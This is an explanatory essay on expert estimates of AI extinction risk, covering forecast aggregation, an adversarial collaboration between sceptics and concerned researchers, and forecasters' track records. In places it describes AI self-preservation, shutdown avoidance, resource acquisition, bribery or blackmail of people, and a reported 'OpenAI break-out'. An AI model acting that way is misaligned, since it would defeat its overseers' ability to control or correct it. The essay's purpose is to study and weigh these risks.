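Researchers make one more choice after everyone has answered. Suppose five experts put the risk at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 90%. Their mean is

(0.1 + 1 + 5 + 20 + 90) / 5 = 116.1 / 5 = 23.2%.

The median is 5%. A third method, popular among forecasters, is the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 20% becomes 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. The five answers become odds of about 0.0010, 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.25 and 9. Multiplying them gives about 0.0000012, and the fifth root of that is 0.0654. Converting back to a probability gives

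0.0654 / (1 + 0.0654) = 6.1%.

So the same five people's answers can give a headline figure of 5%, 6% or 23%. The table shows how each summary changes when one person gives a different answer.

| Change to the five answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2% | 5% | 6.1% |
| 90% becomes 50% | 15.2% | 5% | 4.0% |
| 5% becomes 10% | 24.2% | 10% | 7.1% |
| 0.1% becomes 1 in 15 million | 23.2% | 5% | 0.9% |
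| 0.1% becomes 0% | 23.2% | 5% | 0% |

The mean depends mostly on the highest answers and is almost the same whether a sceptic says one in a thousand or one in 15 million. It is the right summary for someone who thinks one of the five experts is correct but has no idea which. The median is unaffected by how extreme the outer answers are, which protects it from careless or exaggerated ones, but it can jump when an expert near the middle changes their mind.

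The geometric mean of odds depends on the ratios between people's answers, so very low answers can move it as well as very high ones. This makes it vulnerable to the format problem, because a single sceptic who switches from percentages to "1 in X" could cut the group's estimate from 6.1% to 0.9%. A single answer of 0% reduces the estimate to zero, whatever everyone else thinks. Several tournament participants, mostly superforecasters, answered exactly 0% to questions about extinction. Anyone using this method has to drop those answers or replace them with a small number, and either choice affects the result.

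Some forecasters then push the combined estimate further from 50% by raising its odds to a power greater than one. This has often improved accuracy on geopolitical questions. With a power of two, the 6.1% would fall to 0.4%. Researchers can choose the power for elections and wars by checking past forecasts against what happened, but they have no such record for extinction.

### What to report with an estimate

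Anyone publishing an estimate should give the exact question, along with the outcome, deadline and conditions. They should also state whether people answered in percentages or as "1 in X", whether they could enter decimals, and which examples or earlier questions they had seen. If respondents were predicting other people's answers, the publisher should say so wherever the number appears. For risks below 1%, *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* suggests frequencies, which avoid awkward decimals, but advises against comparing "1 in X" figures with different values of X. With a common denominator, the tournament's estimates for extinction from AI would be 38 in 10,000 for superforecasters and 300 in 10,000 for AI experts.

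A report that combines a group's estimates should name the method it used, explain how it handled any answers of zero and, if possible, publish the individual answers. With all five numbers from the example, readers can see that one expert said 90% even though the median is 5%, and can calculate whichever summary suits their decision.

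## Why do informed people disagree?

People on each side of this debate often suspect that the other side has not understood the arguments. The 2022 tournament, in which neither side moved much, could not settle whether that was true, because participants also had to discuss several other dangers. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller project about AI alone. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, calls it an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds.

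### Two months of structured argument

The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. It also recruited 11 concerned participants, mostly AI safety researchers, whom it expected to give more than 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of the concerned group. Because the institute chose people for their disagreement, the size of the gap does not show how common either view is.

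Over eight weeks, the median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. The sceptics read essays on why AI might be dangerous, and most questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and each had to summarise the other's view.

The concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public had responded to AI. The highest final estimate among the sceptics was 2%, and the lowest in the concerned group was 2.4%.

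The project defined existential catastrophe more narrowly than usual, as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so an AI that ruled over billions of people forever would not count. One concerned participant came to think that such a takeover was more likely than they had thought, and extinction or collapse less likely, so they lowered their estimate.

Many sceptics argued that killing everyone is very hard because some people would survive in remote places. This explains only part of the gap, since the medians for AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years were still 32% and 1%.

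In a final survey, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and each group described the other's position fairly well. But a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned position left out one argument from the concerned group's list, that humanity's survival requires many things to go right. The sceptics' own list included the opposite argument, that extinction requires many things to go wrong.

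Both arguments rely on the same arithmetic. If an outcome requires ten steps, each with an 80% chance of happening given the earlier ones, its probability is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Extinction therefore looks unlikely when divided into ten such steps, and so does survival. To choose between the arguments, we need to know which outcome happens by default when some steps fail.

It is not unusual for an adversarial collaboration to end without agreement. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one described a change in beliefs, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated. Some of those scholars could test their theories by running studies together, but nobody can run an experiment to test a forecast about the year 2100.

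### Events that could change their minds by 2030

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's view of a larger dispute. Participants and organisers suggested about 250, and the institute turned the best into 33 questions that took about ten minutes each and four that took about an hour. For the event in each question, participants estimated how likely it was and how high the risk of catastrophe would be if it happened. The organisers then calculated the risk if it did not happen.

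The best question for reducing disagreement was whether METR, or a similar group, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Two participants with the pseudonyms Blake and Yael show how it works. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If evaluators found these abilities, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% and Blake's would barely move, so the gap would grow to about 30.3 points. If they did not, Yael's would fall to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to 19.2 points. Their combined forecast gave the event a 22% chance, so the expected gap was

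0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 = 21.6 percentage points.

That is about one point, or 5%, smaller than their original disagreement. The reduction comes entirely from the case in which evaluators find nothing and Yael becomes less worried.

The table gives each group's median answers, with the concerned group first. The last column shows how much the median pair of opponents should expect their disagreement to change, on a logarithmic scale.

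| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event | Risk of catastrophe if it happens | Expected change in disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | 5.4% less |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 0.2% | 2.1% less |
| AI needs 100 times less computing power within a single month | 15% / 2% | 32% / 0.3% | 1.4% less |
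| The median superforecaster gives extinction from AI at least 5% | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% | 0.6% less |
| The US economy grows by at least 4% a year | 25% / 10% | 25% / 0.1% | 0.1% less |
| AI kills large and increasing numbers of people in two events | 5% / 0.25% | 17% / 1.3% | 0.9% more |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% / 5% | 2% / 0.1% | 2.0% more |
| The world economy grows by over 15% in one year (by 2070) | 43% / 2% | 26% / 0.5% | 5.3% more |
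| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.1% | 10.3% more |

These effects are small partly because the sceptics start from such low estimates. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect to become worried. If they thought they had a 10% chance of seeing evidence that would raise their estimate to 1%, that possibility alone would account for the whole 0.1%. Adding the effects together would also be misleading, because the events are related and the organisers did not ask about combinations. Two or three surprises in the same year might change people's minds far more than one would expect from the table.

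For both groups, the most informative question with a 2030 deadline was whether people they already trusted would change their minds. If most of the named alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant would lower their own from 25% to 6%, but the median sceptic would not change theirs. One sceptic explained that these researchers "seem to think very differently to me".

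Even an event that everyone could observe might not bring the participants' estimates closer together. Ten thought that world economic growth above 15% in a year would mean a higher risk of catastrophe, eight thought it would mean a lower one, and four thought it would make no difference. Some reasoned that such growth would show that people could control very powerful AI, while others would take it as a sign that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous.

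### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups agreed much more about the distant future. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI will outperform people at thinking in more than 95% of economically important fields, and the median member of the concerned group gave 88%. The groups also gave similar chances that AI will eventually do great harm, which included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, or average life satisfaction falling below 4 out of 10.

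| When great harm from AI first happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the columns do not add up exactly. The agreement in the last row is partly due to the milder outcomes, but it still shows that the sceptics did not consider AI harmless. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

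The groups mainly disagreed about how soon AI would take over. The median concerned participant expected it to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450, although three of the 11 sceptics answered "never". Sceptics argued that AI could outthink people by 2100 and still not be in charge, because some important tasks would still need humans, robots would improve more slowly than software, and society might choose not to use the most powerful systems. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely used, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

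### Does unfamiliarity explain low concern?

Most AI researchers have never spent 80 hours on these arguments. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked how well they know the basic ideas. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and 111 responded. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics. Few were safety researchers, and most of those came from a Cambridge AI safety fellowship that also funded the survey.

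Only 21% knew the concept of instrumental convergence well or fairly well. This is the technical name for the argument, mentioned earlier, that power is useful for almost any goal. In total, 37% knew at least a little about it, and the other 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The paper's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had "heard of" it. More people, 47%, knew the alignment problem well or fairly well.

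Field found two outlooks among respondents. Those who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control. Many people held a mixture of views. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that these risks are overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both.

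People who knew less about safety concepts tended to be less worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% thought we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others. But the overall relationship was weak. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and calling the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in answers.

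Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. But the same correlation between knowledge and worry would appear if people who were already worried were more likely to study the subject. Recruiting from a safety fellowship makes this problem worse, because people who join one are usually both knowledgeable and worried. The safety researchers' average answers are all multiples of one-seventh, so they probably come from just seven people, but even a group that small could produce a weak correlation in a sample of this size.

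The survey also included a small experiment in which each respondent read one of four short, randomly assigned texts. Three warned about dangerous technology, and the fourth was a news article about AI that did not mention AGI or extinction. The warnings had no clear effect on opinions. But only 87 people got past this part of the survey, and a few minutes of reading is a weak test of whether education changes minds.

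The adversarial collaboration gave people far more exposure to the arguments, and the sceptics still hardly changed their estimates. But the institute had picked participants who had already heard some of the arguments and rejected them. A typical AI researcher hearing them for the first time might respond differently. A better test would randomly assign some ordinary researchers to a full course on AI safety and compare their estimates with the other researchers' a year later.

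### Values, facts and forecasts

Differences in values may explain only a small part of the disagreement. In *Why They Disagree* (2025, revised September 2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong used language models to extract arguments about AI from almost 500 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk. About 40% of the basic disagreements were over what causes what, 26% over forecasts, 19% over current facts and 11% over values.

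LeCun and Yampolskiy agree that extinction would be unacceptable and have similar views of what AI can do today, but they disagree about whether its abilities will grow gradually and whether people could recover from a serious failure. Koçak and colleagues describe the wider dispute as being about whether AI is something its makers design and control or a process whose abilities and failures they cannot foresee. Field makes a similar distinction between tools and agents.

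One host chose all the podcast's guests. Speakers also often leave their values unstated, so the models had to infer some of them. But the same method found that values accounted for a third of the disagreements about AI companions, so it can detect disagreements of this kind, and it found relatively few in the debate about extinction.

### Will AI pursue aims of its own?

The concerned group's main argument was instrumental convergence, which they thought could apply even to a limited goal. For instance, an AI told to make exactly a hundred cars might keep gathering resources to check its count. They also worried that training could produce the wrong goal. A system might imitate people well on familiar examples without thinking as they do, then behave very differently in a new situation.

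Sceptics replied that an AI could have almost any goal, and that few goals require everyone to die. One pointed out that people kill cockroaches at home but have never tried to hunt down every cockroach on Earth. This is a good argument against deliberate extermination but a weaker one against extinction as a side effect, since humans have wiped out many large animals without setting out to. Sceptics also argued that violence and deception have serious drawbacks, and that AI trained on human writing would probably absorb human values. LeCun's view that machines lack evolved drives also supports the sceptics.

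In 2023, sceptics could add that nobody had seen an AI seek power in practice. That argument became less convincing after the OpenAI break-out, unless weak containment entirely explains the break-out.

### How fast will it become powerful?

Concerned participants expected AI to speed up its own development once it could do research as well as people. They did not think it would need robots, because it could act through computers or bribe or blackmail people into acting for it. Sceptics pointed to self-driving cars, which handled most situations long before they could handle all of them, and to the years businesses take to adopt new tools. One concerned participant called this delay the sceptics' most helpful point.

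The speed of AI progress also affects how much competition a dangerous system would face. If progress is gradual, many systems will have similar abilities, and those with an interest in keeping order could stop one that tried to break into military computers. If one system leaps far ahead, the others could not stop it.

### Will warnings come in time, and will anyone act?

Many sceptics expected dangers to become visible while people could still fix them. Yampolskiy objects that trial and error works only if you survive the error. The concerned group was unsure whether a disaster short of extinction would be good or bad news. It would show that AI is dangerous, but it might also persuade governments to act. In a ten-minute forecast, the group's median estimate rose to 37% if AI killed people in two increasingly deadly events. In an hour-long forecast on the same subject, it fell to 17%.

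On institutions, the concerned group argued that competition rewards companies for being careless and makes international agreements harder. One sceptic thought that AI experts underrate guardrails that are "very good but not perfect". Yet the concerned group's median forecast gave an 80% chance that by 2030 the US would require AI systems to be tested before release, compared with 10% among sceptics. The concerned group doubted that this requirement would help, and neither group's median estimate of the risk depended on it.

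People were also most willing to change their minds on this issue. One concerned participant cut their estimate from 60% to 30%, partly because growing public concern made a slowdown in AI research seem more likely. Evidence about political will can arrive within weeks, but there may be no evidence about a superintelligence's goals until someone builds one.

### Careers, companies and communities

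Each side also has social explanations for the other's beliefs. Communities clearly matter to some extent, since both groups in the collaboration cared most about whether their own peers would change their minds. But this could be reasonable, because when someone whose judgement you trust changes their mind, they have probably learned something. Rosenberg and colleagues thought this explanation more likely than pressure to conform, but they did not test it.

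The concerned group was also more willing to trust long theoretical arguments. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought their position required this, because sceptics can point out that AI has never caused a catastrophe, while anyone predicting one has to explain why the future will differ from the past. Another commenter suspected bias, because safety researchers would be among the most important people in history if right, while superforecasters had little to lose by raising their estimates. Others replied that the institute had chosen these sceptics for their low estimates, so their resistance was weak evidence against the arguments.

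The institute noticed that sceptics were more likely to meet deadlines and spent longer on each question, and wondered whether they were more conscientious. Some early readers guessed that the concerned participants were more open to new experiences. Both ideas remain guesses because nobody gave the 22 participants a personality test.

Financial interests could lead companies to understate or overstate the risk. Nvidia has a reason to play down the danger, while in September 2026 critics accused AI companies of exaggerating it as fear marketing. Ordinary researchers show little sign of either bias, since the median estimates in AI Impacts' 2023 survey were the same in industry and academia. That is weak evidence about chief executives, whose fortunes depend much more on what the public believes.

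Scientists may also give low estimates because they do not want to sound alarmist. Hinton attributed his lower public figure to his colleagues' opinions, so it is not clear evidence of this reluctance. Researchers could measure the reluctance by randomly assigning scientists to answer anonymously or under their own names.

Even a proven motive would not show that a claim is false. An electrician who says your house needs rewiring will earn money if you agree, but the wiring may still be dangerous, and a second electrician can check it. Similarly, anyone can examine the argument for instrumental convergence without knowing who made it. Motives matter more for a gut estimate of 10%, because there is no argument to check and readers have to judge the person who gave it.

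## How reliable are the estimates?

When a forecaster gives no argument for an estimate, readers can still check how the forecaster's earlier predictions turned out. Many of the people who gave the headline estimates also forecast other things, and some of those outcomes are now known.

### Scoring a forecast

Good calibration does not by itself make a forecaster useful. Suppose it rains on three days out of ten. Someone who says 30% every day is perfectly calibrated but never tells anyone which days will be wet. The Brier score also rewards picking the right days. To calculate it, take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result. The forecaster's score is the average over all questions, and lower is better. The person who always says 30% scores

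(3 × 0.7² + 7 × 0.3²) / 10 = 0.21.

Someone who said 90% on the three wet days and 10% on the seven dry ones would score 0.01.

### What the 2022 tournament got right and wrong

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had answers, on subjects such as AI, renewable energy and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four results that AI later achieved.

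| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected AI to progress more slowly than it did, and the superforecasters were further off. If we treat the Olympiad figures as the forecasts of one expert and one superforecaster, their Brier scores on that question are 0.84 and 0.95, respectively. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25, which is much better.

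These forecasters overestimated progress in some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was. The median expert also thought machines would be removing 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year, but the true figure was 0.01 million.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public, whose typical score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of tournament participants. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about things that change slowly. The no-change rule would also give extinction a probability of zero, and it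 would keep scoring well as long as extinction did not happen.

Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, though it still did not beat extending the trend.

### Forecasts of AI since 2022

The same mistake shows up in other forecasts of AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on tests such as MATH, and the superforecasters missed by the widest margins. Steinhardt and the crowd on Metaculus made the best-calibrated predictions.

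People who follow AI closely did better in a survey about 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the answers of 421 forecasters. The survey's organisers had recruited them mainly through a newsletter and social media. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

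| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks, where human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
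| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters were close on most of the tests but badly underestimated revenue, partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. Epoch AI calculates that even if they had started from the correct figure of $6.4 billion and assumed the fastest growth that many of them expected, they would have predicted only about $19 billion.

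The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger that its models could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The median forecaster gave this a 30% chance, and it happened. One result does not show that 30% was wrong, but many forecasters had written that they doubted AI could give much help to people with only basic training, and they were mistaken about this.

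The LEAP panel has also had trouble keeping up with AI progress. In April and May 2026, its members predicted how long a software task, measured by the time it takes a human expert, AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. AI could then manage tasks of 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that before the survey closed, METR measured an Anthropic model at 3.1 hours.

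In 2025 the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous unsolved problems in mathematics. The median estimates for 2030 were 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Live Science reported that OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of these problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, and that its AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours.

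The official scores may not reflect this for years. A problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which set the prizes, accepts the solution, and the earliest it will do so is two years after publication. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster whom the institute interviewed, noticed this rule and gave only a 2% chance for 2027. He will get an almost perfect score on that question even though AI had produced a solution by then, so the scores partly measure how carefully forecasters read the rules.

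Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and it would have been more accurate to assume that anything they promised in six months would take six to 18. Todd had himself argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, but his own forecasts also underestimated progress.

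Company leaders have a much worse record in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website on which only one of five settled predictions had come true by September 2026. The misses include Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Amodei's prediction that AI would soon write 90% of code. The site selects the "loudest" predictions and counts an event that happens six months late as a complete miss. These choices make its results easier to reconcile with Todd's.

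### Why faster progress does not settle the risk

Many forecasters, including some of the best, have underestimated AI progress. To some extent, this implies that they have underestimated the risk of catastrophe too. Suppose someone gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 and, if it does, a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by then. Their overall estimate is 2%. If recent progress convinces them that AGI is 80% likely by 2050, the estimate doubles to 4%.

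But the 5% could also change, in either direction. Faster progress would raise it by leaving less time to make AI safe. Experience with capable systems might lower it, if they turn out to be easier to control than people feared. Forecasters who were wrong about how soon AI would win an Olympiad medal may still be right about whether people can switch it off.

The correction might be limited, because the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was only 1% even when they assumed AGI would arrive by 2070.

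The institute also found almost no relationship between how accurate participants were on the 38 questions and how high their estimates of long-run risk were. If the most accurate participants had been clearly more or less worried than the rest, that would have been some reason to trust their side. But most of the 38 questions had little to do with how AI might cause a catastrophe, so they may have been a poor test.

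More evidence will come from tournament questions that have yet to resolve. For example, experts gave a 9% chance, and superforecasters 1%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* also says that the institute wants to find out what LEAP's most accurate members believe about other subjects. Even if those members agreed about extinction, someone would have to decide how much weight to give their skill at predicting test scores when judging their forecasts of extinction.

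### Why nobody can score an extinction forecast

The tournament's median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. If humanity survives, two forecasters who gave those estimates will receive Brier scores of 0.0009 and about 0.00001 on the question. The difference is so small that the Olympiad question alone would count more than 130 times as much in comparing the two forecasters.

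To see how much evidence we would need, imagine watching many separate worlds like ours until 2100. We start out thinking that the two forecasters are equally likely to be right, and we want odds of 20 to 1 before choosing between them. If a world survives, the second forecaster had given that result a probability of 99.62% and the first had given it 97%. Each surviving world therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the second forecaster by

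0.9962 / 0.97 = 1.027.

The chance that all 113 worlds survive is about 3.2% if the true risk is 3%, and about 65% if it is 0.38%. After 113 surviving worlds, the odds are therefore 1.027¹¹³, or just over 20 to 1, in favor of the lower risk.

We have only one world to observe. If we start with even odds on which forecaster is right and the world survives to 2100, the odds will move only to 1.03 to 1 in favor of the second. A catastrophe would be stronger evidence for the first, who thought it almost eight times as likely as the second did, but nobody would be left to update the odds. Counting each decade as a separate case would not help much either, since AI in the 2050s may be nothing like AI in the 2020s.

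### The case against using the numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not base decisions on such estimates. They do not object to forecasts made for research or private decisions, but they argue that a government needs to justify its policies to the people they burden. They consider three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic, and think all three fail for existential risk from AI.

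One way to estimate a risk is to use past cases, as insurers do. The forecaster has to choose a set of similar cases, called a reference class, and this choice always involves some judgement. For car accidents, the choice might change the estimate by only 20%. Philip Tetlock, who pioneered the study of superforecasters, has argued that even an event that looks unique, such as Greece leaving the eurozone, belongs to wider classes, such as countries withdrawing from international agreements. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for politics but think extinction from AI is much less like anything in the past. People have suggested comparing it with animal extinctions or the industrial revolution, but neither shows how likely we are to build superintelligence or lose control of it.

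The second way is to derive the probability from a reliable theory. Scientists can do this for asteroids. They can work out how often large impacts should occur from the thousands of small ones they have seen, and they can use data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin harvests. No comparable theory connects small AI accidents to large ones, so scientists can't work out how often a superintelligence would escape control from a hundred chatbot failures.

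That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They point out that after months of discussion, a quarter of the tournament's AI experts put the risk of extinction at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero, at least 100 times lower. The participants' written reasons contained few quantitative models and much the same speculation about superintelligence that anyone might offer.

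Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record on other questions, which often leads people to trust their judgement, is little evidence of how well they estimate the chance of rare events. In their thought experiment, one forecaster always gives the true probability of an event. Another also knows the true probability but never gives an estimate below 1%, so they put a one-in-a-million event at one in a hundred. The two answer different sets of questions, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Each would need to answer about a trillion questions for us to be 95% sure that the better forecaster gets the better Brier score, a common measure of accuracy. With the logarithmic score, another common measure, each would need to answer about a hundred million.

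Those totals are so large mainly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck in the choice of questions outweighs the difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, around 100,000 would be enough. Their answers would differ only on the roughly 1,000 questions about events with a true chance below 1%. A contest made up entirely of such questions could therefore reveal the cautious forecaster's error after about 1,000 of them, because about five of the events would happen and the cautious forecaster would have predicted ten.

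Few people would complete such a contest, but AI forecasters might. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but that researchers still need to learn how quickly this skill declines as questions become less ordinary. A test on rare events would help show how well forecasters judge small probabilities, but not whether someone who is good at predicting bridge collapses is also good at predicting the behaviour of a superintelligence. This is Narayanan and Kapoor's more basic objection.

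They also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because of self-selection and partly because a high p(doom) can be a sign of commitment in AI safety. The logarithmic score may also raise estimates, because it gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who says 0% about something that then happens. They argue that someone unsure of the right number will therefore pick one near the top of their range. Under either scoring method, though, that person's best answer is the average of the range. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10% should say about 5%, which is also the right probability to bet on, so an estimate that looks high isn't necessarily inflated.

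Narayanan and Kapoor say that if we trust any of the estimates, we should prefer the superforecasters' to the experts', because past research found that trained forecasters do better. They wrote this before the tournament's results came in. The results so far show that the two groups were about equally accurate overall, and that the experts were more accurate on AI questions.

### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

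A month after the essay appeared, *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) defended giving probabilities for rare and distant events. Molly Hickman, who works for the prediction platform Metaculus, argues that probabilities make forecasters accountable, since anyone can keep track of who predicts AI progress accurately. Hickman also argues that probabilities complement descriptions of possible futures, which do not show how likely each one is.

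The point about accountability applies best to the steps leading up to a catastrophe, where the two sides largely agree. Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasting AI milestones if the questions are about something important. They cite a Metaculus question on which forecasters gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040. They agreed with the forecast, but only because the question defined intelligence as passing certain graduate exams. Narayanan later helped write the first LEAP paper, in which Karger and colleagues report forecasts of AI's abilities, use and effects, the kind of forecasting he and Kapoor had recommended.

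In the FAQ from AI Impacts, Katja Grace replies that every policy on a new technology relies on guesses about the future, with or without expert estimates. A government deciding whether to regulate AI carefully or rush ahead is guessing how large the harms will be. If nobody has a trustworthy model, she would rather use the stated guesses of many well-informed people than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge.

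This is a good reason not to ignore experts, but it does not make their numbers accurate. Grace herself thinks the survey results are often a better reason for urgent further study than for acting on the exact figures. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept most of that, but they think governments should ignore the combined answers of researchers who have not explained their reasoning.

The essay is weaker where Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. A reader commented under the essay that uncertainty "cuts both ways". If nobody can estimate the risk reliably, it is hard to see how anyone could be confident that a policy would raise it. Narayanan and Kapoor promised to defend the claim in a later essay. They also argue that the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict people's freedom, but that is a principle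 about how governments should behave, and it does not make low estimates any more reliable than high ones.

Another reader raised a problem that neither side had discussed, which is that AI risk has no obvious "do nothing" baseline. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids as if nobody will try to deflect one, and then work out how much a deflection programme would help. But AI companies already try to make their products controllable, because customers want products that do what they ask. An estimate of "the risk if we do nothing" therefore depends on how much of this work the forecaster includes in the baseline. Two forecasters could agree about everything else and still give different answers because one expects companies to spend heavily on safety.

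### Building an estimate from steps

Another way to answer the charge of guesswork is to break the risk into smaller questions, as Growiec and Prettner did with their four probabilities. Readers can then see where a number came from, and some of the smaller forecasts can be scored. For example, we can already compare forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive with actual progress. But breaking up the risk doesn't make it easier to check whether a superintelligence would have dangerous goals, and the probability assigned to that question can greatly change the overall estimate.

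Multiplying the steps also creates a problem, which Alex Bates tried to address in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. He argued that averages are misleading when people are very unsure about each step, and that the true risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI is more likely than not to be below 3%. His best estimate was about 1.6%, whereas the organisers of the contest he entered with the essay considered anything from 7% to 35% reasonable.

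A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, and we think the probability of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. There are four equally likely combinations:

- 10% and 10%, for a risk of 1%
- 10% and 90%, for a risk of 9%
- 90% and 10%, for a risk of 9%
- 90% and 90%, for a risk of 81%

The risk is 9% or less in three of the four cases, so we probably live in a fairly safe world. But the mean of the four risks is 25%, and someone betting on a catastrophe should use that figure. The same reasoning applies to betting on drawing a red ball from one of four urns, chosen at random, in which 1%, 9%, 9% and 81% of the balls are red. The median and the geometric mean are both 9%, which leaves out most of the danger because it comes from the one bad case.

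Readers of *Dissolving AI Risk* disagreed about which kind of average Bates should have used. One commenter understood why he chose a geometric mean but thought he was much too confident in the choice. Bates replied that he had sounded more certain than he intended and that there was also a reasonable argument for ordinary means. The ordinary mean is the better choice for estimating the probability of a catastrophe, but Bates's presentation is more useful for judging whether further research would probably be reassuring.

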